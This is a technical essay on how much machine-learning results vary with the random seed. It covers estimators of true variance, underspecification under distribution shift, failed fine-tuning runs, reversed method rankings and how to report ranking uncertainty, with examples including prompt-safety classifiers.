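Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, trained a small image network from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 60,000 seeds for each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. Someone who tuned the seed could have picked a network that scored above 95%.

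To find out whether high-scoring networks were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and checked whether networks that did well on the first half also did well on the second. The top quarter on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best single network was not above average there. When networks were trained for only four passes through the data, scores on the two halves were clearly correlated, so those networks did differ in quality.

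### Estimating the true variation

The true SD is the standard deviation, across seeds, of the accuracy that each network would have on an unlimited test set. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get test item $i$ wrong. If errors on different items are independent of one another across runs, accuracy on $n$ items still varies between runs, with variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

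Items that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, add nothing to this sum. Items on which the runs split evenly add the most. Real differences in quality come on top, because a better network gets many items right together. Jordan therefore subtracts the sum from the observed variance:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{Var}(\text{accuracy}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

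This is an unbiased estimate of the true variance, provided that the test items are independent draws from the source of interest. It equals the average covariance between errors on two different items. For the CIFAR-10 networks it gives:

| Passes through the data | Observed SD (points) | SD expected from independent errors | Estimated true SD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
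| 64 | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.033 |

The calculation needs a record of which items each run got right. With only a few runs, both the variance of accuracy and the variance for each item should be computed with the number of runs minus one as the divisor. The estimate can then be negative, which means the runs show no sign of real differences.

Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task. The smaller model had an observed SD of 0.80 points and a true SD of 0.21. The larger model had an observed SD of 2.24 and a true SD of 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues gained several points by picking the best of hundreds of runs of the larger BERT, and some of that gain could therefore carry over to new data. With the smaller model, the top 15% of seeds on the validation data scored only 0.09 points above average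 on the test data.

The larger BERT's spread is partly due to the training recipe. Jordan trained for three passes and started at the highest learning rate. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) recommends raising the learning rate gradually at the start and training for longer at a lower rate, which makes failures much rarer.

### A shortcut for tasks with two answers

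Many papers give only an error rate and the size of the test set. For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan derived an approximation for the variance between equally good runs:

$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}$$

With 10% error and 2,000 test items, the expected SD is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{2 \times 2000}} = 0.005$$

or 0.5 points, even if every run is equally good. If the observed SD is 2.0 points, the true SD is about $\sqrt{2.0^2 - 0.5^2}$, or 1.94. Variances subtract, so half a point of noise hardly matters beside a spread of 2 points.

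The binomial formula used earlier, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives a standard error of 0.67 points for the same test. It estimates how much one network's score would vary across new sets of test items. Here the items stay the same and the network changes, so the score varies less, because most items get the same answer from every run.

The shortcut depends on calibration across runs. Take all the prompts that 30% of runs label unsafe. The runs are calibrated if 30% of those prompts really are unsafe, and likewise for every other percentage. For prompts that a share $q$ of runs label unsafe, the average error rate is then

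$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

and the variance per item is $q(1-q)$, exactly half the error rate. Jordan tested the shortcut on 511 two-answer tasks made by dividing CIFAR-10's ten categories into two groups, and it explained 99.6% of the differences in spread between tasks.

Calibration can fail, especially under shift, where all the runs may make the same mistakes. Suppose every run gets the same 100 of 2,000 items wrong and the runs split evenly on another 200. The error rate is still 10%, but the noise has an SD of only 0.35 points. The shortcut would subtract too much and underestimate the true SD. It can also subtract too little, if the runs disagree more than their error rate would suggest.

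The shortcut can also fail in distribution. In the prompt-safety experiments of Alderete and colleagues, the fully fine-tuned encoder had an error rate of about 15.4% on 1,709 test prompts, so the shortcut predicts an SD of 0.67 points. The observed SD over 15 seeds was 0.39 points. The runs all started from the same checkpoint and probably shared many mistakes, such as those on prompts with doubtful labels.

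### Using disagreement between runs

The shortcut doesn't require calibrated runs if it uses disagreement between runs instead of the error rate. Let $D$ be the share of test items that one run gets right and another gets wrong, averaged over all pairs of runs. Two runs disagree on an item with error probability $\varepsilon_i$ with probability $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$, so the variance from independent errors is exactly $D/(2n)$. The error rate is a good substitute for $D$ only if the runs are calibrated.

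Zhou and colleagues report how often their five fine-tuned RoBERTa-large models agreed, which makes the calculation possible for their two-answer tasks. They tested on the tasks' standard validation sets, so the table uses the sizes of those sets. It also converts the reported spreads to the usual SD for five runs.

| Task | Items | Disagreement between runs | Expected SD from noise (points) | Observed SD (points) |
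| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 40,430 | 4.0% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 5,463 | 3.2% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 3,270 | 5.2% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense twice?) | 638 | 20.9% | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| RTE, SuperGLUE version | 277 | 28.2% | 2.3 | 20.4 |

On the first three tasks, test-set noise could explain the whole spread. The error rate would have been a poor substitute for disagreement on BoolQ, where it predicts 0.48 points. On RTE, nearly all the variation is real. An SD of 20 points around a mean of 69.6% suggests that some runs failed and scored close to chance, while the others did well.

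### Larger differences under shift

To see how distribution shift affects the true SD, Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch on ImageNet and tested them on five sets of images. These results use the full estimator, so they don't depend on calibration.

| Test set | True SD (points) |
| --- | --- |
| ImageNet validation | 0.034 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
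| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The two test sets designed to match the training distribution have the smallest standard deviations. On sketches, the best and worst of 50 runs would typically differ by more than a percentage point in true accuracy.

No seed was robust across the shifted test sets in general. A network's score on sketches explained about 0.1% of the variance in its score on ObjectNet. The strongest link was between sketches and ImageNet-R, at 14%, probably because ImageNet-R also contains many sketch-like pictures. Scores on the ImageNet validation set explained less than 1% of the variance on each shifted set. Miller and colleagues found strong correlations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but their models differed widely in quality. Runs of a single recipe have almost no true variation in in-distribution accuracy that could predict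 their out-of-distribution accuracy.

### Underspecification

Jordan does not establish why distribution shift increases the true SD. A plausible explanation is underspecification, a term that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made prominent in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently on data from other sources. The training data don't determine which of these networks results, so it can depend on the seed.

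In the two-number example of feature distortion, the spread between seeds grows with the shift. Because $x_2$ was always 0 in training, its final weight depended on the head's starting value and was 1.25 in one model and 1.41 in the other. The two models make identical predictions in distribution, but their predictions differ by 0.016 when $x_2$ is 0.1 and by 0.16 when $x_2$ is 1.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry (2024) analysed a similar effect for logistic regression in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. A model's behaviour on test data depends more on its starting weights when those data vary in ways the training data don't cover. Pretraining can help by supplying good starting weights.

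In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same BERT checkpoint 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. On ordinary validation examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

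In the training data, two sentences that share most of their words usually have the same implications. A model can therefore do well either by checking for shared words or by working out who did what to whom. Both strategies give the right answer on most ordinary validation examples, so accuracy on those examples can't show which one a model uses.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in several fields, including image recognition and medical imaging. For instance, models that detected eye disease equally well in photographs from camera types in the training data varied more in accuracy on photographs from a new camera type.

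### Scores that split into two groups

Underspecification can split the runs into two groups when two distinct solutions fit the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fully fine-tuned CLIP models to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical. They trained on one kind of object, such as random squiggles, and tested on others, such as photographs of everyday things.

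A CLIP vision transformer trained on squiggles had a median accuracy of 99.6% on new squiggles and at least 96.7% on each of the three other kinds of object. Four of its five seeds scored close to 100% on all three out-of-distribution tests, while the fifth did much worse on all of them. A CLIP ResNet-50 trained on handwritten characters split similarly, with three good seeds and two poor ones. According to Tartaglini and colleagues, each model's runs differed only in how training examples were grouped into batches.

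The two combinations of model and training data that generalised best were the only ones whose runs split into separate groups on all three OOD tests. A combination that never learns the general rule can look very stable across seeds because every run fails in the same way.

Five seeds give little information about how often a recipe fails. If one of the five runs fails, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1% to 72%.

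### Prompt-safety classifiers

Alderete and colleagues provide recent figures for LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same tests. Their appendix gives these standard deviations over 15 seeds for models with a classification head at the conventional learning rates:

| Model and method | Aegis, ID | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder, full fine-tuning | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
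| Encoder, LoRA | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 19.6 |
| Decoder, full fine-tuning | 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 15.0 |
| Decoder, LoRA | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 15.5 |

Test-set noise explains little of the OOD spread. The variance for a single item can't exceed 0.25, so independent errors can't produce an SD above $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, whatever the calibration. That limit is 0.4 points each for the 15,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and the 15,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. It is about 1 point for ToxicChat, because toxic prompts make up only 7.3% of the set but count for half of the balanced accuracy.

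The in-distribution SD was a poor predictor of the other SDs. With full fine-tuning, the encoder varied a fifth as much as with LoRA on Aegis, but equally on WildJailbreak. The LoRA decoder varied slightly less on WildJailbreak than in distribution, probably because its average there was only 54.5%, and runs that are all close to chance have little room to differ.

The share of harmless prompts flagged as unsafe varies especially widely between seeds. For the LoRA encoder it averaged 37.9%, and runs one standard deviation below and above that mean would flag 18% and 58%. Much of this variation may come from shifts in how readily a model answers "unsafe", which move the scores on harmless and harmful prompts in opposite directions and so change balanced accuracy less. The variation still matters a great deal to anyone deploying a safety filter, because they can't tell from a single run which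 rate to expect.

### Certified robustness

A network's accuracy also doesn't always determine how it responds to small changes in its input. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured the share of images for which a program could prove that no change of at most $\epsilon$ to each pixel would alter the network's prediction. They trained ten small networks from scratch on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten to spot frost in pictures of the surface of Mars.

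At $\epsilon = 0.007$, the digit networks had an average certified robustness of 54.3% with an SD of 28.9 points, while their accuracy had an SD of only 0.057 points. The contrast is partly due to Le and Cao stopping training once each network's test accuracy reached 99.4%, which kept the accuracies close together. It also depends on $\epsilon$. Average certified robustness fell from 81.6% to 22.3% as $\epsilon$ rose from 0.006 to 0.008, so small differences in how much change each network tolerates become large differences in the score. At that rate, 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in $\epsilon$.

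Le and Cao tested each network on only 100 images, so test-set noise alone could produce an SD of up to 5 points. This hardly matters for the digit networks, whose scores on the two halves of the 100 images had a correlation of 0.97 or more. The frost results are harder to interpret because the SD was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six values of $\epsilon$, close to what noise alone could produce, and the correlation between halves was as low as 0.31. They take the low correlations as a warning that a seed that does well on these images may not do well on new ones. But with ten networks and 50 images in each half, the correlations are too imprecise to show how much of the variation is real.

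### Methods that barely vary

The accuracy of some fine-tuned models hardly varies between seeds, even on data unlike their training data. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet to resist images altered to mislead it, then tested it on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Over five seeds, their method's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.02 points on ordinary images and 0.04 on altered ones.

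Averaging over 16 datasets makes the SDs look smaller. On a single dataset of ordinary images, the method's SD was typically about 0.14 points. If the datasets vary independently, averaging divides that by four, which roughly matches the published figure. An average can also hide one unstable dataset. A competing method, QT-AFT, had an SD of 0.20 for its average on ordinary images, almost all of it from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where its SD was 2.91.

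Accuracy on individual datasets can still be very stable between seeds, even under a severe shift. On ordinary sketches, the seven fine-tuning methods that Cui and colleagues compared had SDs between 0.03 and 0.14 points, including test-set noise. The networks that Jordan trained from scratch had a true SD of 0.257 points on the same kind of test.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the checkpoint can already do. CLIP averaged 65.6% on the 16 datasets before any fine-tuning, and a head made from category names leaves no new weights to initialise randomly. Every run therefore started with most of the tested behaviour already in place. The models that Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned also came from CLIP, but they had to learn a new rule from 6,400 pictures that were consistent with more than one solution, so small differences between runs could determine which solution a model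 found.

The training recipe also affects how much accuracy varies between seeds. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the observed SD on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated true variance increased fivefold. Removing data augmentation gave 3.5 times as much variance as removing 80% of the training images, though both changes lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%. In the prompt-safety experiments, the fully fine-tuned encoder's in-distribution SD was 1.5 points after 12,000 training prompts and 0.4 after all 29,095. So a large SD may come from a short or badly tuned training run, which is worth checking for before attributing the spread to the adaptation method.

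All of these comparisons either start from a single checkpoint or train from scratch, so they don't measure how much the accuracy of fine-tuned models varies with the pretraining seed.

### Reporting the spread

Each method needs its own SD on each test set. Pooling the SDs of LoRA and full fine-tuning, or using the in-distribution SD for every test, would have given badly wrong estimates for the prompt-safety models. The SD is uncertain when there are few runs. If scores are roughly normal, a 95% interval for the true SD runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed SD with five runs, and 0.7 to 1.6 times with fifteen. These multiples apply to the full seed SD, including test-set noise.

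Individual scores can show that runs fall into separate groups, which an SD can't. Suppose four runs score 98% and one scores 60%. The mean is 90.4% and the SD is 17.0 points, but no run scored near 90%, and the mean plus one SD is above 100%. The median is 98%, which gives no sign of the failed run. A plot with one point per run shows the split. Tartaglini and colleagues report medians in their main results but plot every seed in an appendix, where readers can see the two groups.

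The encoder scores from Alderete and colleagues on the Aegis test prompts, at the conventional learning rates, show how much a fuller summary adds:

| Method | Runs | Mean (%) | SD (points) | Lowest (%) | Median (%) | Highest (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | 15 | 82.57 | 1.99 | 77.71 | 82.96 | 84.59 |
| Full fine-tuning | 15 | 84.63 | 0.39 | 83.90 | 84.67 | 85.17 |

Three low runs account for most of LoRA's spread. Without them, its SD would be 0.81 points. They belong in the results because someone training a single LoRA model at that learning rate would risk similarly low accuracy.

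Dropping failed runs makes an unreliable method look better than it is. The experimenter should define failure before training, state how many runs met the definition, and give results both with and without those runs. For models that write a reason after their verdict, Alderete and colleagues decided in advance to exclude any run whose answers reached the length limit more than 1% of the time. This removed one of the ten seeds, and they report that their results come from the other nine. If a run crashes because a machine broke, the experimenter can repeat it with the same seed, since the crash has nothing to do with the method.

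Saving every run's answer to every test item makes it possible to estimate the true SD later, along with other measures of stability. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, call the SD of scores a narrow measure and compare it with six others at different levels of detail. Disagreement between runs is one such measure of stability. Two WiC models from Zhou and colleagues gave different answers to about a fifth of the questions, so a user who replaced one with the other would see many answers change even if the accuracy stayed the same.

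## Why a ranking from a few runs can reverse

Suppose method A is 1 point more accurate than method B on average over all seeds, and both have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds. An experimenter who trains each method three times will see B ahead more than a quarter of the time. Different tuning or a more severe distribution shift can also reverse a ranking, but in this example only the seeds change.

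### The chance of a reversal

Let $d$ be the true gap, $s$ the seed SD of each method and $n$ the number of runs per method. The average of $n$ independent runs has variance $s^2/n$. The variances of the two averages add, so the observed gap has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. It is centred on $d$, and the worse method comes out ahead whenever it falls below zero. If scores are normally distributed, the probability of that is

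$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For a true gap of 1 point, this gives:

| Runs per method | Seed SD 0.4 | Seed SD 2 | Seed SD 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.9% | 36% | 41% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% | 34% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 21% | 30% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 13% | 23% |
| 15 | under 0.01% | 9% | 18% |

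The fully fine-tuned encoder in the prompt-safety experiments had a seed SD of 0.4 points on the in-distribution Aegis prompts and 3.0 on the out-of-distribution WildJailbreak prompts. If two methods both varied that much and were 1 point apart on each test set, three runs of each would almost always rank them correctly in distribution but could easily rank them wrongly out of distribution. The gap between methods can also grow under shift. Linear probing beat full fine-tuning by almost 18 points on ImageNet-A, and a seed SD of 3 points would hardly ever reverse that order.

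When the methods have different SDs, $\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}$ replaces $s\sqrt{2}$. One unstable method is enough to make a comparison unreliable. If the SDs are 2.0 and 0.4 and each method has three runs, a 1-point gap reverses 20% of the time. The formula also assumes a fixed set of test items, and a different set could change the ranking even with the same trained networks.

### Working back from an observed gap

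A results table shows the observed gap between two methods, not the true gap, so readers want to know how likely it is that the order is wrong. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) defines this as the probability that the second-ranked method is at least as good as the first, given the published results. That probability can't exceed 50%, because the observed lead is always evidence for the leader. The paper's calculation covers only the noise from a finite test set.

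Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added seed variation. For one trained model per method, with seed SDs $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$, the squared standard error of the gap becomes

$$\text{SE}^2 = \text{SE}_{\text{test}}^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2$$

A larger test set shrinks only the first term. If both methods have a seed SD of 1 point, an observed lead of 1 point has a 24% chance, $\Phi(-1/\sqrt{2})$, of being in the wrong direction even with an unlimited test set. The lead would have to reach 2.3 points to bring this chance below 5%. In simulations by Sanchez and colleagues, which used finite test sets, it had to exceed 3 points. They took the 1-point SD from studies with fewer than 200 test cases each, so it probably includes some test-set noise that the formula then counts twice. They acknowledge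 that they may overstate the problem for large test sets.

The chance that a ranking is wrong also depends on how large the true gaps between methods tend to be. Suppose one method leads another by 2 points after three runs each, and the standard deviation (SD) across seeds is 2 points. If true gaps of every size are equally plausible beforehand, the leading method has an 11% chance of being the worse one. But most new methods differ little from older ones. If true gaps are normally distributed around zero with an SD of 1 point, that chance rises to 26%.

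Reporting only statistically significant gaps doesn't remove the problem. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes how a significant difference can still have the wrong sign or exaggerate the true difference. If the true gap is 1 point, the standard deviation across seeds is known to be 2 points, and each method is run three times, a test at the 5% level finds a significant difference only 9% of the time. Those significant differences average 3.9 points in size, almost four times the true gap, and about one in 19 favours the worse method.

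### The winner's inflated score

Suppose a paper compares five equally good methods, again with a seed SD of 2 and three runs each. Each average has a standard error of 1.15 points. The largest of five standard normal draws is 1.16 on average, so the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy by about $1.16 \times 1.15$, or 1.3 points. Seed noise alone puts the winner an average of 0.8 points ahead of the runner-up and 1.7 points ahead of the mean of the other four.

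The inflation grows with the number of methods and shrinks with the number of runs:

| Equally good methods | Inflation with 3 runs each (points) | Inflation with 15 runs each (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

If someone retrains the winner with new seeds, its score will drop on average by the amount it was inflated, so a drop of a point or two needn't mean the replication went wrong. The inflation is smaller when one method is far better than the rest, because it would have won even without lucky seeds.

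*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the same effect for public leaderboards of language models, where the luck comes from the choice of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering problems, two systems shared first place in February 2026 with 79.2%. The paper estimates that this score is 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

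Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest values came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. To check their correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average discrepancy for the top model from 2.38 points to 0.73. They did not run the models again, so any variation between repeated runs would be additional.

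### Occasional failed runs

The reversal formula assumes normally distributed scores, an assumption that fits poorly when a method sometimes fails. If one run in five fails, the chance that three runs include no failure is $0.8^3$, or 51%. The chance is 33% for five runs and 11% for ten.

Suppose method A scores 85% in four runs out of five and 55% in the other, which gives a mean of 79%. Method B always scores 83%. A is 4 points worse on average, but comes out 2 points ahead whenever the sample contains no failure:

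| Runs per method | Actual chance that A comes out ahead | Chance from the normal formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 51% | 28% |
| 5 | 33% | 23% |
| 10 | 11% | 15% |

A sample without a failed run has a small SD, so its error bars don't show the risk of failure. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports 59 runs of each of 36 fine-tuning recipes, which combine nine language models with four training-set sizes. It tested several rules for deciding whether a recipe is good enough to use. Even a rule that subtracts two SDs from the mean approved more recipes after five runs than after 59, because small samples often contained no collapsed run. With 59 runs, there is still about a 5% chance of missing a failure that affects one run in twenty.

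Whether A is the worse method depends on whether the user can detect failed runs and restart them. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, ten failed runs on RTE all had a training loss that stayed close to its starting value, so an engineer could have spotted them without test data. Method A could then include restarting any run whose loss doesn't fall. Getting a working model would take 1.25 runs on average, and that model would beat B.

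Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026), in *Below the Noise Floor*, found frequent failures with a more recent model. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights to pick the right software function for a request, using a memory-saving form of LoRA. The baseline learned from correct labels alone. The alternatives added distillation, in which the small model also learns from a larger model's answers, or other extra training objectives. These are four of the eight methods that they ran with at least three seeds:

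| Training method | Seeds | Mean accuracy (%) | SD (points) | Seeds below 55% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 6 | 82.6 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Distillation phased in during training | 4 | 82.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Distillation throughout | 5 | 61.1 | 22.1 | 2 |
| Distillation only where the larger model is right | 3 | 57.1 | 48.7 | 1 |

The method in the last row scored 0.9% on one run and averaged about 85% on the other two. It would have ranked first of the eight methods on those two runs alone, but it ranked last with the third included. On one seed, distillation throughout training beat the baseline by 6 points, although its mean is 21 points lower. No two seeds ranked the methods in the same order. Some of this variation in order is probably test-set noise, since there were only 111 test requests. All the methods used the same learning rate, and tuning it separately for each might have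 prevented some of the failures.

In another comparison by Sumit and colleagues, adding descriptions of the functions to the prompt seemed to raise accuracy by 3.78 points, but the two figures came from different subsets of the data. On the same data, with three seeds each, descriptions lowered mean accuracy by 2.70 points. The SDs were 6.3 and 10.9 points, so if the runs are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 7.3 points, which is too large to establish that descriptions hurt accuracy.

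### Rankings that changed in practice

In an early demonstration, *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) reran two systems for finding names in text, changing only the seed. The main difference between the systems was that one processed the letters of each word with a convolutional network and the other with a recurrent one.

| System | Published score | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest |
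| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 |
| Recurrent | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 |

The medians rank the two systems in the opposite order from the published scores. If the medians are close to the true means, the reversal formula gives a 28% chance of getting the wrong order from one run of each system. Seed luck may not fully explain the reversal, because the published convolutional score is higher than the score of any of the 86 reruns. Reimers and Gurevych found no significant difference between the two ways of reading letters on this task when everything else was equal. Their reruns therefore support a claim about the two complete systems but provide little evidence about the component that distinguished them.

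These networks started from pretrained word vectors but were otherwise trained from scratch. Researchers have since found unstable rankings with pretrained language models. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), for example, self-training based on majority votes changed a model's accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points on three seeds, so a paper with only the first seed would have reported an improvement.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared GPTQ and AWQ, two methods that compress a model by storing its weights with 4 bits each. Both use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh tested four models on two benchmarks with five seeds, and each seed selected the sample that both methods used. In five of the eight model-benchmark pairs, GPTQ did better with at least one seed and AWQ did better with at least one other.

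The average over five seeds was more stable. Singh resampled the seeds and the test questions many times, and in six of the eight cases the method with the better average changed in fewer than 5% of resamples. Individual seeds can disagree even when the average is stable. If 90% of all seeds favour the same method, 41% of five-seed sets will still contain a disagreement, even though the average usually identifies the better method.

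The size of the gap between methods strongly affected how consistent their ranking was across seeds. On one combination of model and benchmark, the methods differed by 9.7 points and their ranking was the same for every seed. On another, they differed by 0.6 points, while each method's scores ranged over 3.5 points or more across seeds.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) also found small differences hard to detect. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break a language model's internal activations into simpler, more interpretable parts. Chanin trained four variants that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each, and scored them on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics separated the variants more clearly than chance would.

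On nine of the other 27 metrics, the best variant was different for each seed. If the four variants were equally good and each seed's winner were random, this would happen with probability $\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2}{4}$, or 37.5%, so we would expect it on about ten of the 27. The winners on these 27 metrics therefore look much like random picks. The variants may still differ in quality, but finding out would take better metrics or more runs.

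Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, found that the choice of datasets and hyperparameters changed the ranking of seven anomaly detection algorithms far more than the seed did. When they varied the datasets, hyperparameters, accuracy measure and seeds, five of the seven algorithms each came first in more than 10% of the resulting settings. They recommend using at least 200 datasets.

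That doesn't mean seeds matter little when fine-tuning large networks. Several of these algorithms, such as nearest-neighbour search, involve little or no randomness, and each ranking normally covered 100 datasets, which would average out much of the seed noise. Averaging over the three test sets in a typical small fine-tuning comparison would remove less of it. But the study is a good reason not to spend the whole budget on seeds when the claim is about tasks in general.

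### Reporting ranks with their uncertainty

The bootstrap, which treats the observed runs as a stand-in for all possible runs, can show how firmly the data support a ranking:

1. For each method, draw as many runs as it has, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all. If the methods share checkpoints or training samples, draw those jointly for all methods.
2. Draw test items with replacement in the same way, using the same items for every method.
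3. Average each method's scores and rank the methods.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often each method takes each rank.

An 80% rank interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of a method's ranks. Resampling both runs and items matters if the claim is about methods. In simulations with a seed SD of 0.01, *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) found that intervals from resampling items alone contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Adding runs didn't help, because it also narrowed the intervals.

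On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues found that the two systems tied for first place ranked first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, while the third-placed system ranked first in 26.4%. The 80% interval for each leader's rank ran from 1 to 6.

The ordinary bootstrap is overconfident when methods are nearly tied, because its resamples are centered on the observed gap. If two methods are equally good, any gap is due to chance, yet in about a fifth of experiments the bootstrap will give one of them at least a 90% chance of being best. Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing 268 tasks per resample instead of the benchmark's full 500, which makes the noise in each resample larger relative to chance gaps. The mathematical justification requires large samples, so it provides little support for using this method with five runs.

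The probability of being best can also mislead when it appears alone. Take three methods with these invented estimates:

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard error | Chance of 1st | Chance of 2nd | Chance of 3rd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 83.0 | 0.3 | 29% | 48% | 23% |
| B | 83.0 | 0.3 | 29% | 48% | 23% |
| C | 82.5 | 3.0 | 41% | 4% | 54% |

Because C's accuracy is so uncertain, it is the most likely to be best and also the most likely to be worst. Medical researchers have the same problem when they rank treatments. In *Exercise Interventions for PTSD*, resistance exercise had a 47.9% chance of ranking first and yoga had a 40.4% chance, but yoga had the better average rank. *Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA* advises against ranking treatments only by their probability of being best, and recommends plotting each treatment's chance of taking each rank.

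The probability that the better method has the higher mean in an experiment approaches 100% as the number of runs grows. Some papers report a different quantity under a similar name. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), the "probability of improvement" is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another. If the true gap is 1 point and the seed SD is 2 points, the better method's chance is 64%, regardless of the number of runs.

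Rank intervals can also come from significance tests. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, test every pair of models, correcting for the number of tests. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it. For example, if a method is significantly worse than one of its four rivals and significantly better than two, its rank interval is 2 to 3. The tests can also check whether a gap exceeds a margin, such as 2 points, so that tiny but significant differences don't separate the ranks.

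How precise a ranking looks depends heavily on what counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 language models on questions from 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 combinations as separate observations, each model had a distinct rank. When they used the 57 subjects as the observations, many intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. Treating each answer from each run as independent would create the same false precision in a comparison of fine-tuning methods.

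A table can then show methods in tied groups. Xu and colleagues go down the ranking and add models to a group as long as all their rank intervals share at least one rank. This puts 13 of the 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified in the top group with 80% intervals, and 29 with 99% intervals. Methods in the same group can't be reliably ordered from the data, but that doesn't show they are equally good. The last method in one group may also be indistinguishable from the first in the next, so it helps to publish the intervals beside the groups.

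None of these intervals predicts a method's rank on a new test set. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) predicts it by combining the rank intervals from several tasks, assuming the new task comes from the same population. This procedure needs at least three tasks to give a useful interval, and with three, the highest coverage it can guarantee is 50%. Guaranteeing 90% coverage would take more than 19 tasks, far more than most papers on fine-tuning under shift have.

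### What resampling five seeds cannot show

Resampling reuses the observed runs, so it can't produce a kind of outcome that none of them had. If one run in five fails on average, about a third of five-run samples will contain no failures, and every resample from those will look stable.

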